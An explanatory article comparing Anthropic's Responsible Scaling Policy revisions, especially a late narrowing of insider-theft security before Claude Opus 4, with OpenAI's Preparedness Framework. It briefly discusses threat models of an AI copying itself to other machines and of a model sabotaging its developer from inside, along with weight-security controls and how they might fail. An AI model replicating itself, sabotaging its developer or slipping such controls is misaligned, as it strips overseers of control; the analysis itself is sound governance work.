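# Amending an AI safety policy shortly before its commitments would bind

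## What does an AI safety policy commit a developer to, and when does it bind?

On May 14, 2025, the AI developer Anthropic amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) so that the security it promised for its more dangerous models no longer had to stop certain insiders from stealing them. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security.

An AI safety policy, or frontier safety framework, is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies have since revised their rules, as is normal in a young field. A revision made days or weeks before a release raises more concern, because the developer may be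 loosening a promise just as it would start to restrict what the developer can do. Judging whether this has happened requires knowing what the developer promised and when the promise would have applied.

### The if-then promise

The core of such a policy is an "if-then commitment," an idea Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023. He explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, delaying release or further development if necessary. He saw this as a compromise that both people who expect dangerous models very soon and people who never expect them could accept, since the skeptics would be agreeing to little more than running tests. A developer can therefore make the promise without changing much of what it does, but may have to make major sacrifices once a model meets the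 condition.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 14, 2025 until the company replaced it on February 24, 2026, is a clear example of this structure. Anthropic called the "if" a capability threshold and the "then" the required safeguards. Its CBRN-3 threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic measured this help against what the same people, starting with no expertise but given funding and up to a year, could do with the online resources of 2023. It admitted it was unsure exactly where to draw the line. It kept a list of the specific capabilities that would count, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and an industry body but considered too sensitive to publish.

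A model at CBRN-3 needed both halves of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The deployment half covered misuse. It required that attackers with realistic resources be highly unlikely to get catastrophic help from the system consistently, and that Anthropic find and close any gap quickly. The security half covered theft of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 security had to hold against organized criminals and corporate spies, among others, but not against a state that singled Anthropic out. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

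Other thresholds required different safeguards. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic needed the security half of those safeguards and a written case that the company had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. For models that could substantially help a state weapons program, Anthropic expected to require the ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet written.

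### From the first test to release

Under version 2.2 a new model went through up to five steps.

1. Preliminary assessment. Anthropic asked whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. Either of two things counted: a fourfold rise in effective compute (a gain in test performance equal to what four times the training computation would bring), or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. A model below both marks needed no further testing, though the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could order it anyway.
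2. Comprehensive assessment. Anthropic had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold. Its staff mapped the likeliest routes to harm, tested for the skills those routes need, and tried hard to draw the skills out. They used versions of the model without safety training, on the assumption that an attacker might get around that training. They also forecast how far scores might rise before the next round.
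3. Capability decision. The findings went into a Capability Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. If it was, the baseline protections, ASL-2, were enough, and the model could skip the next step.
4. Safeguards decision. Otherwise Anthropic had to bring in ASL-3 and argue in a Safeguards Report that its protections met the standard. The same two people decided. In parallel, the company checked that the model did not need ASL-4.
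5. Release. The two officers informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults, and the company could then deploy the model and train stronger ones.

The developer's decision about a model's capabilities triggers the commitments, even without a finding that the model is dangerous. Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold if it could not show that the model fell well short of it. The company expected a long period in which it could not show that models were close to the threshold but also could not rule out the risk.

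Claude Opus 4 fell in that gap. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3, and that it might remove the protections if further tests cleared the model. It presented activating them as a precaution that its policy allowed. In the fuller report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it likewise explained that it had begun the work because it expected models with a growing risk of meeting the threshold. Under the wording of version 2.2, though, activating the protections looks closer to a duty than a precaution, since a model that Anthropic had not cleared was treated as having exceeded the threshold.

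A commitment that binds when a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability will bind more often as test results become less reassuring. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could ever fully rule out such a capability. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. It still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, its newest model at the time, had not crossed the threshold.

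A safety policy's commitments can bind before a model is released. Version 2.2 set conditions for when Anthropic could "deploy or store" a model, so a finished model that no customer had used could already need ASL-3 security. Training another model of equal or greater capability also required ASL-3 security, although the deployment safeguards could wait. An amendment made a week before launch may therefore come after the storage rule has started to bind. Outsiders who count from the launch date, because it is the date they can see, may overestimate how early the amendment came.

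### What happened if the safeguards were not ready

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a series of fallbacks for a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards before Anthropic could provide them. A developer can avoid the burden of such fallbacks by amending its policy.

The mildest step was a faster or simpler interim measure that gave the same level of assurance. For example, Anthropic might block some of the model's answers, hand certain subjects to a weaker model, or keep the weights on an isolated network. If no interim measure was enough, the company had to replace a deployed model with one below the threshold until it could meet the deployment standard, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also could not train models as capable as the one in question. If a model in training reached that level, Anthropic would pause the training until ASL-3 security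 was in place and sufficient.

Deleting a frontier model's weights destroys a very costly asset, and pausing training gives competitors time. But Anthropic expected to need these harsher steps rarely, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures themselves and had promised to choose, among those that were safe enough, the one that disrupted customers least. They still had to show that any substitute was as good as ASL-3. A developer that rewrites the standard no longer has to show this for the requirements it removed.

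### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's rules have the same if-then form with different labels. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025, has two capability levels. High means that a model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Critical means a meaningful risk of a new kind of route, one with no ready precedent. OpenAI tracks three areas:

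| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from end to end against reasonably hardened targets | Finds and builds working attacks on many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal |
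| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research and development |

When a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must apply security controls while developing it. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. At the Critical level, it must have safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI had not specified what would be good enough at Critical, so its policy required it to halt further development of such a model until it had.

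OpenAI also assigns the burden of proof differently from Anthropic. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and other evidence to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. If the automated test results stay below levels that OpenAI set in advance, the group may conclude that the model has not crossed it. OpenAI extends its Critical precautions to models that it forecasts will reach that level, but for High it made no promise like Anthropic's to treat a model as having crossed the threshold whenever it cannot rule that out. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and again before outside release.

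### Who can change the rules

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote these commitments for themselves. Anthropic (2026) called its policy a voluntary framework when announcing version 3.0. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that such policies had little outside oversight or enforcement, and he did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities for long. Company frameworks have since served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI now has a separate document for the European rules, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and still uses the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach, including where that goes further than the law.

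Each company may also amend its rules. Anthropic needs its board's approval, and OpenAI uses its ordinary decision process. Both describe their policies as living documents, as OpenAI does in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective July 8, 2026, was the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework again after its Astra model neared the Critical level in cybersecurity.

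Developers sometimes say in advance that they plan to amend a policy shortly before a trigger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company, whenever it moved a model up to ASL-3, to add any further thresholds for which ASL-3 would be too weak. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, which it had good reason to do because the framework specified no Critical safeguards.

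### Late amendments and their five forms

A late amendment is a change to a safety policy made shortly before a model would trigger the commitment being changed. There is no agreed number of days for "shortly". It is harder to establish that a model would trigger the commitment, because this requires a judgment about the model under the old wording, and the developer usually holds most of the evidence. Calling an amendment late implies nothing about motive. Late amendments can in principle tighten rules, but the contentious ones loosen them.

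Imagine a developer with a single rule: if a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, outside experts will attack its filters for 30 days before anyone uses it. A week before launch, the developer could loosen the rule in any of these ways:

- Weaker safeguard: the 30 days of attacks become ten.
- Redefined threshold: "help a novice" becomes "guide a novice through every step with no other assistance".
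- Narrower scope: the rule now covers public launches only, so selected customers can have the model at once.
- Deleted commitment: the developer strikes out the rule.
- Added exception: the rule lapses if a rival has already released a similar model.

One edit can fit two of these descriptions, and the description is a poor guide to how much the policy changed. Redefining a threshold leaves every safeguard in the text and so looks less drastic than deleting one, but it can have the same effect on the model about to launch. Redefinition is also the change most often open to an innocent explanation, since developers do learn that an early definition measured the wrong thing.

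### Reinterpreting and breaking a policy

A developer can also escape a commitment by reinterpreting its text without changing it. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decided how to read unintentionally ambiguous wording, and Anthropic would aim to clarify it in the next update. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision on whether its framework covers a doubtful case. Looser standards leave more room for reinterpretation. A critic on the forum LessWrong complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that "sufficiently minimize" is almost meaningless, because the phrase could apply equally well to any level of danger. If so, OpenAI could considerably lower its safeguards for High capability without changing the text.

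A developer that uses an exception already written into its policy, and meets the exception's conditions, is applying the policy, not amending it. Anthropic and OpenAI both included exceptions about rivals. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI may adjust its requirements only after rigorously confirming that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

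A developer breaks its policy when it acts against a rule that is still in force. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, which was a trivial breach. It had also replaced the placeholder tests for autonomy named in the policy, although on one reading of an ambiguous passage it needed to amend the policy first. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. Version 2.0, which took effect the same month, lengthened the interval to six months and resolved the ambiguity. The public can compare versions 1.0 and 2.0 to see what changed, but must rely on Anthropic's own account of the late evaluations and the replaced tests.

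## How did Anthropic drop its promise to define the next safety level first?

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy covered in detail only ASL-2, the level for the models the company had in September 2023, and ASL-3, the level it expected to need next. Anthropic left ASL-4 for later but promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on." By the time the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, it had removed that promise from its policy in two steps and announced only the second.

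### A promise to stay one level ahead

In 2023 Anthropic thought it was too early to say what ASL-4 models would be able to do or how to contain them. It compared its policy to building an airplane while flying it, since it would have to act on some parts before it could write others. Defining safety levels one step ahead meant that it would always have rules for its next model. Although Anthropic did not put it this way, it also meant that the company would write the rules for a dangerous capability before it had a model with that capability ready to release.

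Version 1.0 states the promise several times, in different words. In its list of commitments, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model, which meant before it continued training past the point where the ASL-3 tests gave a warning. Among the requirements for ASL-3, it promised to define ASL-4 capabilities as well as the tests. Neither passage promises to define ASL-4 safeguards. But Anthropic explained in a footnote that "ASL-N" referred primarily to a set of safety measures, so a promise to "define ASL-4" would most naturally include the measures. Anthropic had therefore promised the public at least a threshold and a set of tests, and, on the broadest reading, safeguards too.

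Anthropic presented these commitments as serious constraints. In 2023, it described its policy as a formal directive of its board. It also recommended that developers expect a missed deadline to directly affect whether they could keep training models and ship products on time. In version 1.0, it expected most amendments to be incremental, and it foresaw substantially loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

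### October 2024: a later deadline and no fixed tests

Version 2.0, which took effect on October 15, 2024, moved the deadline for defining ASL-4 from training to deployment. Anthropic still promised to add the thresholds that would require ASL-4, and to assess any model that needed ASL-3 against them before deploying it. But it could now train an ASL-3 model and find out how capable it was before setting those thresholds.

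The company also gave up defining its tests in advance. Under version 2.0, it would use the best tests available at the time to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. It reasoned that predefined tests might miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. This argument is reasonable, but it is incompatible with a promise to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below.

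Anthropic did not tell readers that the promise had changed. Its changelog listed what it considered the most notable changes, including some as small as the upkeep of a public web page, but left this one out. In the same document, Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog, a standard its October entry did not meet. One commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong critique of version 2.0, compared the two texts and asked whether the company had removed the requirement to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, which it had.

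### March 2025: the promise ends

Anthropic announced the decision in version 2.1 of the policy, effective March 31, 2025. In the changelog on the last page, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" a commitment to define the evaluations for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds do not naturally come in discrete levels, so keeping the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

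This explanation has some merit. In version 2.1, Anthropic split October's single threshold for AI research into two. The lower, AI R&D-4, required ASL-3 security despite its number. The higher, AI R&D-5, required at least ASL-4 security. A model would reach it by speeding up AI progress enough to fit two years of gains at the 2018–2024 pace into one year, or about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. With thresholds like these, a developer cannot define "the next level" all at once as a single thing.

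However, untidy levels do not explain why Anthropic gave up the lead time, because it could have promised to write the tests and safeguards for each threshold well before any model came near it. The 2023 promise required Anthropic to work a full level ahead. Version 2.1 required it to describe a threshold's safeguards "as soon as feasible," and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached that threshold.

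The split also lowered expectations for security. In October, Anthropic had expected a model at the single threshold to need stronger protection than ASL-3, enough to stop theft by states, especially if the model dramatically accelerated AI progress. In March it settled on ASL-3 security for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had never made the stronger protection a firm requirement for such a model, so this was a smaller change than deleting a commitment. But in the changelog, Anthropic said only that it had separated the thresholds and added detail.

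Anthropic plainly disclosed its decision to drop the promise in the changelog at the end of version 2.1, but not on its page of policy updates. There it described the version as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider its thresholds but not the old one it replaced, so a visitor would have thought that Anthropic had only added a promise. Anthropic reprinted the changelog entry in version 2.2 on May 14, so it had disclosed the decision at least eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. It left the October 2024 entry unchanged, so the changelog still gives the impression that the 2023 promise lasted until March 2025, although the training deadline and the fixed tests had ended in October.

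### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

The deletion attracted wider attention on May 22, 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the AI newsletter *Obsolete*, accused the company of releasing a model it treated as ASL-3 without first defining ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked.

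This was a poor answer. In the October revision, Anthropic still promised to set ASL-4 thresholds before deploying a model like Opus 4, and it dropped what remained of the commitment in March. The 2023 footnote had already explained that the levels referred to safety measures, so that was not new in October either. More fundamentally, a promise about what a developer will do when it reaches ASL-3 is useful only if it is still in force then.

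Anthropic sent Obsolete a better reply after publication, saying that its current policy did contain thresholds for ASL-4. An Anthropic employee made the same point online, citing CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and added that the company had tested Opus 4 against both before release and found that the model did not need ASL-4. CBRN-4 supports the reply. It covers substantial help to a state weapons program, which Anthropic provisionally defined as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. AI R&D-4 does not support the reply, because it required only ASL-3 security. The research threshold that required ASL-4 security was AI R&D-5.

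Obsolete answered that Anthropic had also promised to define the warning tests, and that the policy did not contain them. The two sides were largely talking about different parts of a definition:

| Part of the definition | When Anthropic promised it in 2023 | State when Opus 4 came out |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: what a model must be able to do | Before training an ASL-3 model | Done, with CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 |
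| Tests: what would show a model getting close | Before training an ASL-3 model | Anthropic had run tests, but had not set them out in its policy |
| Safeguards: what the developer must then do | By the time it reached ASL-3, on the broadest reading | Not done, apart from the aim that security should stop theft by states |

Anthropic tested Opus 4 for the higher thresholds, which mattered most for the safety of releasing it. Defining the tests before training would have added a different protection, because a developer that chooses its tests after seeing a model can choose ones the model will pass. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but under the 2023 promise outsiders would not have had to trust Anthropic on that point.

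The missing safeguards are the larger gap. If the tests had shown that Opus 4 was at CBRN-4, the company would have had no published standard to apply. It would have had to hold back a finished model while it wrote one, and each week of careful drafting would have cost it sales. Working a level ahead would have avoided this, at least if the 2023 promise covered safeguards.

Obsolete also asked what a commitment means if a company can retract it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic could not update its policy at any time, because every change required the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That procedure limits who can change a promise, but it doesn't ensure that the public learns of the change. Obsolete later updated its article to acknowledge that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's version history, did discuss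 the change. It still thought that Anthropic should flag more clearly any change important enough to require consulting the Trust.

### Three other rules that Anthropic loosened in October 2024

In version 2.0 Anthropic also relaxed three rules about testing, and for these it gave its reasons at the time.

The first concerned autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. Under version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 once it passed half of a set of simpler tasks that pointed toward this ability. Each task would take a human expert two to eight hours, and a model passed if it succeeded once in ten tries. One sample task was to write a program that spread by itself across poorly secured machines. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this trigger into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would do more testing, speed up its preparations, and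 aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, but ASL-3 was no longer required. The company explained that it had originally wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that abilities at this level did not warrant ASL-3.

The new trigger was the ability to replace an entry-level researcher or to dramatically accelerate AI progress, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* considered a much higher threshold. But the old trigger was less precise than it looked, because Anthropic had published only five sample tasks. A commenter on the critique pointed out that such a small sample could easily make a model look safer than it was. A model that can do half of all such tasks will pass two or fewer out of five about 50 percent of the time. The small sample was a good reason to write a better test, but Anthropic could have done that without raising the threshold.

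Anthropic also extended the testing interval from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that the shorter interval had made its teams put frequency ahead of thorough testing and better methods. The critic accepted six months for the time being but objected to the wording, because Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due. If it checked every two months, it could check at five and a half months, find no assessment due, and not check again until seven and a half. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy already required an assessment at least every six months. The critic did not doubt that this was the intention, but wanted a commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

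The third change removed a safety margin. In version 1.0, Anthropic set its tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and it tested again after every fourfold increase. If the danger began at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model that just missed it at 99 would be tested again at 396, well before the dangerous level. Anthropic replaced this buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model's results might improve before the next round of tests, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict such margins with confidence.

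Anthropic had a fair case, because a buffer that nobody can measure gives limited protection. But in its review of the policy's first year, it had admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. It thought this was acceptable because capabilities were improving smoothly, but it expected that it might need quantitative predictions later. Anthropic was therefore dropping a requirement that it thought it might need more as its models improved.

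In the same review, Anthropic also admitted that some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best, or having the model reason step by step. It concluded from the year that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. It promised to track gaps like this one in future, but for the other three lapses it chose flexibility and changed the policy.

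Anthropic left one broken promise off its list. In 2023 it promised to publish a fuller account of its ASL-2 security once the research organization RAND released a report on protecting model weights. According to a commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, RAND published the report in May 2024, but Anthropic never published the account.

The critic complained more broadly that in version 2.0 Anthropic had replaced specific measures with general standards, which would do little to restrain a company whose leaders doubted the danger. After some discussion the critic partly relented, because nobody yet knew which security measures would matter most, and committing to particular ones could waste effort. But general standards leave more to the judgment of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the critic wanted outside auditors to check their decisions. An Anthropic employee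 answered that no third party could currently do such an audit. Someone from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disagreed and thought that developers' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than a shortage of auditors.

### How close were the old triggers?

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on October 22, 2024, one week after version 2.0 took effect. The available evidence suggests that its models were still some way short of the old capability triggers, although the timing looks suspicious. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an employee who stress-tested Anthropic's safety measures wrote that the last round of tests had significantly underestimated the models, but that the models were so far from the thresholds that better testing would probably not have changed the result. The critic, who objected to Anthropic's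 handling of the autonomy threshold, agreed that no model had crossed it. Both were discussing models tested before the amendment, and both relied on Anthropic's own measurements.

The testing interval is different because a duty that falls due every three months is always close to binding, and Anthropic had just missed a deadline. But it had openly reported the lapse, and a delay of three days suggests that the company was more likely tired of the schedule than hiding something.

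Version 2.1 came out on March 31, 52 days before Opus 4, and this time the old trigger was much closer. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic would have needed its ASL-4 tests before it trained the model past the first ASL-3 warning. Developers finish most of a model's training and testing before release, so that point may well have come before March 31. If so, the promise would already have been binding when Anthropic announced its end. Anthropic did not break its own rules, because it had quietly removed the training deadline five months earlier.

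## What did Anthropic change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4?

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic rewrote one footnote in its policy, which defined the insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to stop. Insiders are people who could misuse a trusted position to steal a model. The footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded every insider with access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on May 22.

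This is the easiest of the late amendments to reconstruct, because Anthropic published both wordings, both dates and its reasons. Most of the dispute is about how well Anthropic's security met the old wording, and Anthropic did not publish that assessment.

### The old footnote and the new one

In both versions, Anthropic listed "internal employees" among the attackers that ASL-3 security had to resist, alongside criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies. A footnote to "internal employees" excluded some of them.

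| | Version 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Version 2.2, May 14, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that Anthropic promised to reduce | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders out of scope | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Meaning of "sophisticated" | Not defined in the footnote | Has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request time-limited access |

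The old wording put an insider out of scope only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state, while the new wording requires only one of these conditions. Excluding all state-compromised insiders probably mattered little, since Anthropic's main text already excluded state programs that target the company specifically, including by compromising insiders. The larger change was to exclude highly sophisticated insiders who act for themselves, for a criminal gang or for a rival company.

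Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. A researcher who can request an hour on a system that processes the weights is "sophisticated", even if unskilled. Without a way into those systems, even a skilled hacker in the recruiting department is a "basic" insider.

### Three employees who want to steal Claude

Suppose three Anthropic employees each decide, for money, to copy the weights of Claude Opus 4 and sell them. No government is involved.

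| Employee | Access to systems that process weights | Did ASL-3 security have to withstand them before May 14? | And after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who maintains the servers that run Claude | Persistent | Yes | No |
| Researcher who can request a few hours on those servers | Time-limited, on request | Yes | No |
| Office employee in the finance department | None | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" in the table is qualified, because before the change Anthropic promised strong controls against most, but not all, insider risk. A determined engineer might have succeeded without Anthropic breaking its promise. But the company did have to argue that its controls dealt with people like the engineer and the researcher. After the change, it had to make that argument only about people like the office employee, who would first need to break into the servers.

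If a foreign intelligence service recruited the office employee, the new wording would also exclude them from its scope, even though they have no access.

Anthropic did not say how many employees had moved out of scope, or what counts as a system that processes model weights. The words "can request" are also unclear. If any employee may file a request, nearly everyone at the company counts as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic presumably meant a smaller group, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is 5 percent of the staff or half.

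On its policy updates page, Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision." The revision was short, but whether it was minor depends on the number that Anthropic left out.

### Anthropic's reasons

Two of Anthropic's capability thresholds called for ASL-3 security, and in the changelog Anthropic gave a reason for each.

CBRN-3 covers help with weapons for people with basic technical training. Here, Anthropic was concerned about many users getting a model without its guardrails. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's protections. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought those employees did not significantly affect the risk.

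This reasoning has considerable merit. Anyone with an account can use a jailbreak, whereas a thief has to run a very large model on their own hardware or find somebody who can. But Anthropic counted the people who might steal the model, and the number who end up with it matters more. One employee who posts the weights online gives them to everybody. Anthropic also expected to strengthen its defenses against a newly found jailbreak within days to weeks, but it cannot recall a leaked copy. In the report it published with Opus 4, Anthropic explained that stolen weights would let attackers escape its monitoring and have the long, repeated exchanges that its threat model centered on. That explanation is consistent with the changelog only if theft by an insider was very unlikely.

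Anthropic argued that the threat at AI R&D-4, the threshold at which an AI system could replace an entry-level researcher, comes from an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, so it generally does not depend on theft.

Security against theft was the only part of ASL-3 that Anthropic required at AI R&D-4, and it dealt with sabotage separately, through a written case. If theft hardly mattered at this threshold, as this argument implies, Anthropic had no reason to require protection against criminals and corporate spies either. But it kept that requirement and dropped only the protection against insiders.

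Neither reason relied on new information. Both thresholds were already in version 2.1, which Anthropic had published 44 days earlier with the stricter footnote. The company may simply have thought harder about insiders while preparing its first ASL-3 release, when the problem would be likely to come up. It did not say what prompted the change.

### Greenblatt's objections

On May 23, the day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, publicly accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety policy at the last minute. He disagreed with both of Anthropic's reasons for the change.

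He pointed out that people may steal a model for reasons unrelated to weapons, and that more people will want to steal models as they become more valuable. A model stolen for commercial reasons could still spread widely, and users tend to get better over time at drawing out its capabilities. But he was somewhat sympathetic to the view that security matters little at CBRN-3.

He was much less sympathetic about AI research. A model that can do a junior researcher's job would also work faster and more cheaply than a person and be superhuman at some narrow tasks, so it could seriously speed up AI research, including for a hostile or less careful developer who got hold of it. Anthropic had considered what such a model might do inside the company, but not what somebody else might do with a copy.

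Greenblatt's strongest point was that ASL-3 security has to be good enough for every model up to the threshold that requires ASL-4. For AI research, that threshold was AI R&D-5, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Greenblatt guessed that a model just past AI R&D-4 would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, and that Anthropic might not require ASL-4 security until research was something like five times as fast, or later still if its measurements lagged. Throughout that range, the standard would not require protection against an engineer with access to the weights. He thought AI R&D-4 should probably trigger ASL-4 security instead. Anthropic had also just dropped its promise to define each level ahead of time, so nobody knew when a stronger standard would be ready.

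This objection mattered little for Opus 4 because CBRN-3 was Anthropic's reason for applying ASL-3 to that model. It became more relevant as Anthropic found AI R&D-4 harder to rule out, and the insider exclusion stayed in force until February 2026.

Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could exclude insiders without weakening its defense against outsiders. Organized cybercrime stayed in scope after May 14, and criminals often get into a company by hacking an employee and using that person's access. He suspected that "systems that process model weights" covered anyone who could work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, which might be a large share of the technical staff. A company that is not secure against those employees may not be secure against criminals who have taken over one of their accounts.

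His last objection was about employees. One of the easiest ways for security-minded staff to judge their company's defenses is to ask how easily they could steal the weights. If the company doesn't aim to stop them, they learn much less from the answer about whether it is keeping its promise, and they have fewer grounds to complain.

Greenblatt did not think the change made Opus 4 very dangerous. He wrote that temporarily lower security for this model was not a big deal, and that most other AI companies had worse safety policies. He objected mainly to how much outsiders had to take on trust.

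### What security was in place by May 22?

Anthropic had been working on ASL-3 security for months. In October 2024 it published a list of planned measures, which it described as non-binding. Several dealt with the same people it later excluded. Anthropic planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to model weights, grant only temporary access, give researchers tools that worked without direct access to the weights, and hire outside experts to simulate insider attacks.

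After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model. By the time Opus 4 came out, it reported that it had added more than 100 security controls. It had 5.2 percent of its employees working in security or closely related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need.

Two of the controls apply directly to insiders. Under two-party control, an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, a measure it called egress bandwidth control. A large model's weights take up a lot of space, so the limit makes stealing them slow and the thief more likely to be caught. For instance, if the weights filled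 1,000 gigabytes and the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 100 days.

Two-party control works well against a hacker with one stolen account, because a second person has to approve access. It does much less against the researcher in the example above, who has a good reason to ask for access and will probably get it. Once that researcher is in, the limit on outgoing data becomes one of the main obstacles. Anthropic described its limit as "preliminary" and expected to make it very hard for a thief to get the weights out unnoticed only "over time."

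Anthropic also reported that it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls, and that its first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect. Outside auditors had examined the initial design and suggested important improvements. These problems are unsurprising in a new security program, but they suggest that the attackers Anthropic excluded, insiders with legitimate access, were among the hardest for it to stop in May 2025.

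Stronger protection would also have slowed down research. When a reader asked Greenblatt how security could do this, his examples included requiring a second, randomly chosen person to inspect all the code and commands an employee runs on the weights, and cutting the office and data center off from the internet.

Anthropic still guarded against these people despite the exclusion. Two-party control applied to them, and Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it would continue to improve its protections against more sophisticated insiders. In the longer report, Anthropic listed them as out of scope and referred readers to version 2.2 for the definition, without mentioning that the definition was eight days old.

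### Was Anthropic already breaking its policy?

Greenblatt's most serious concern was that Anthropic might have been out of compliance before it changed the rule, holding a model for some time without the security it had promised. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed it. He thought the company had probably reached this point with Opus 4 before May 14. He also asked why Anthropic would change the standard if its security had already met it by then.

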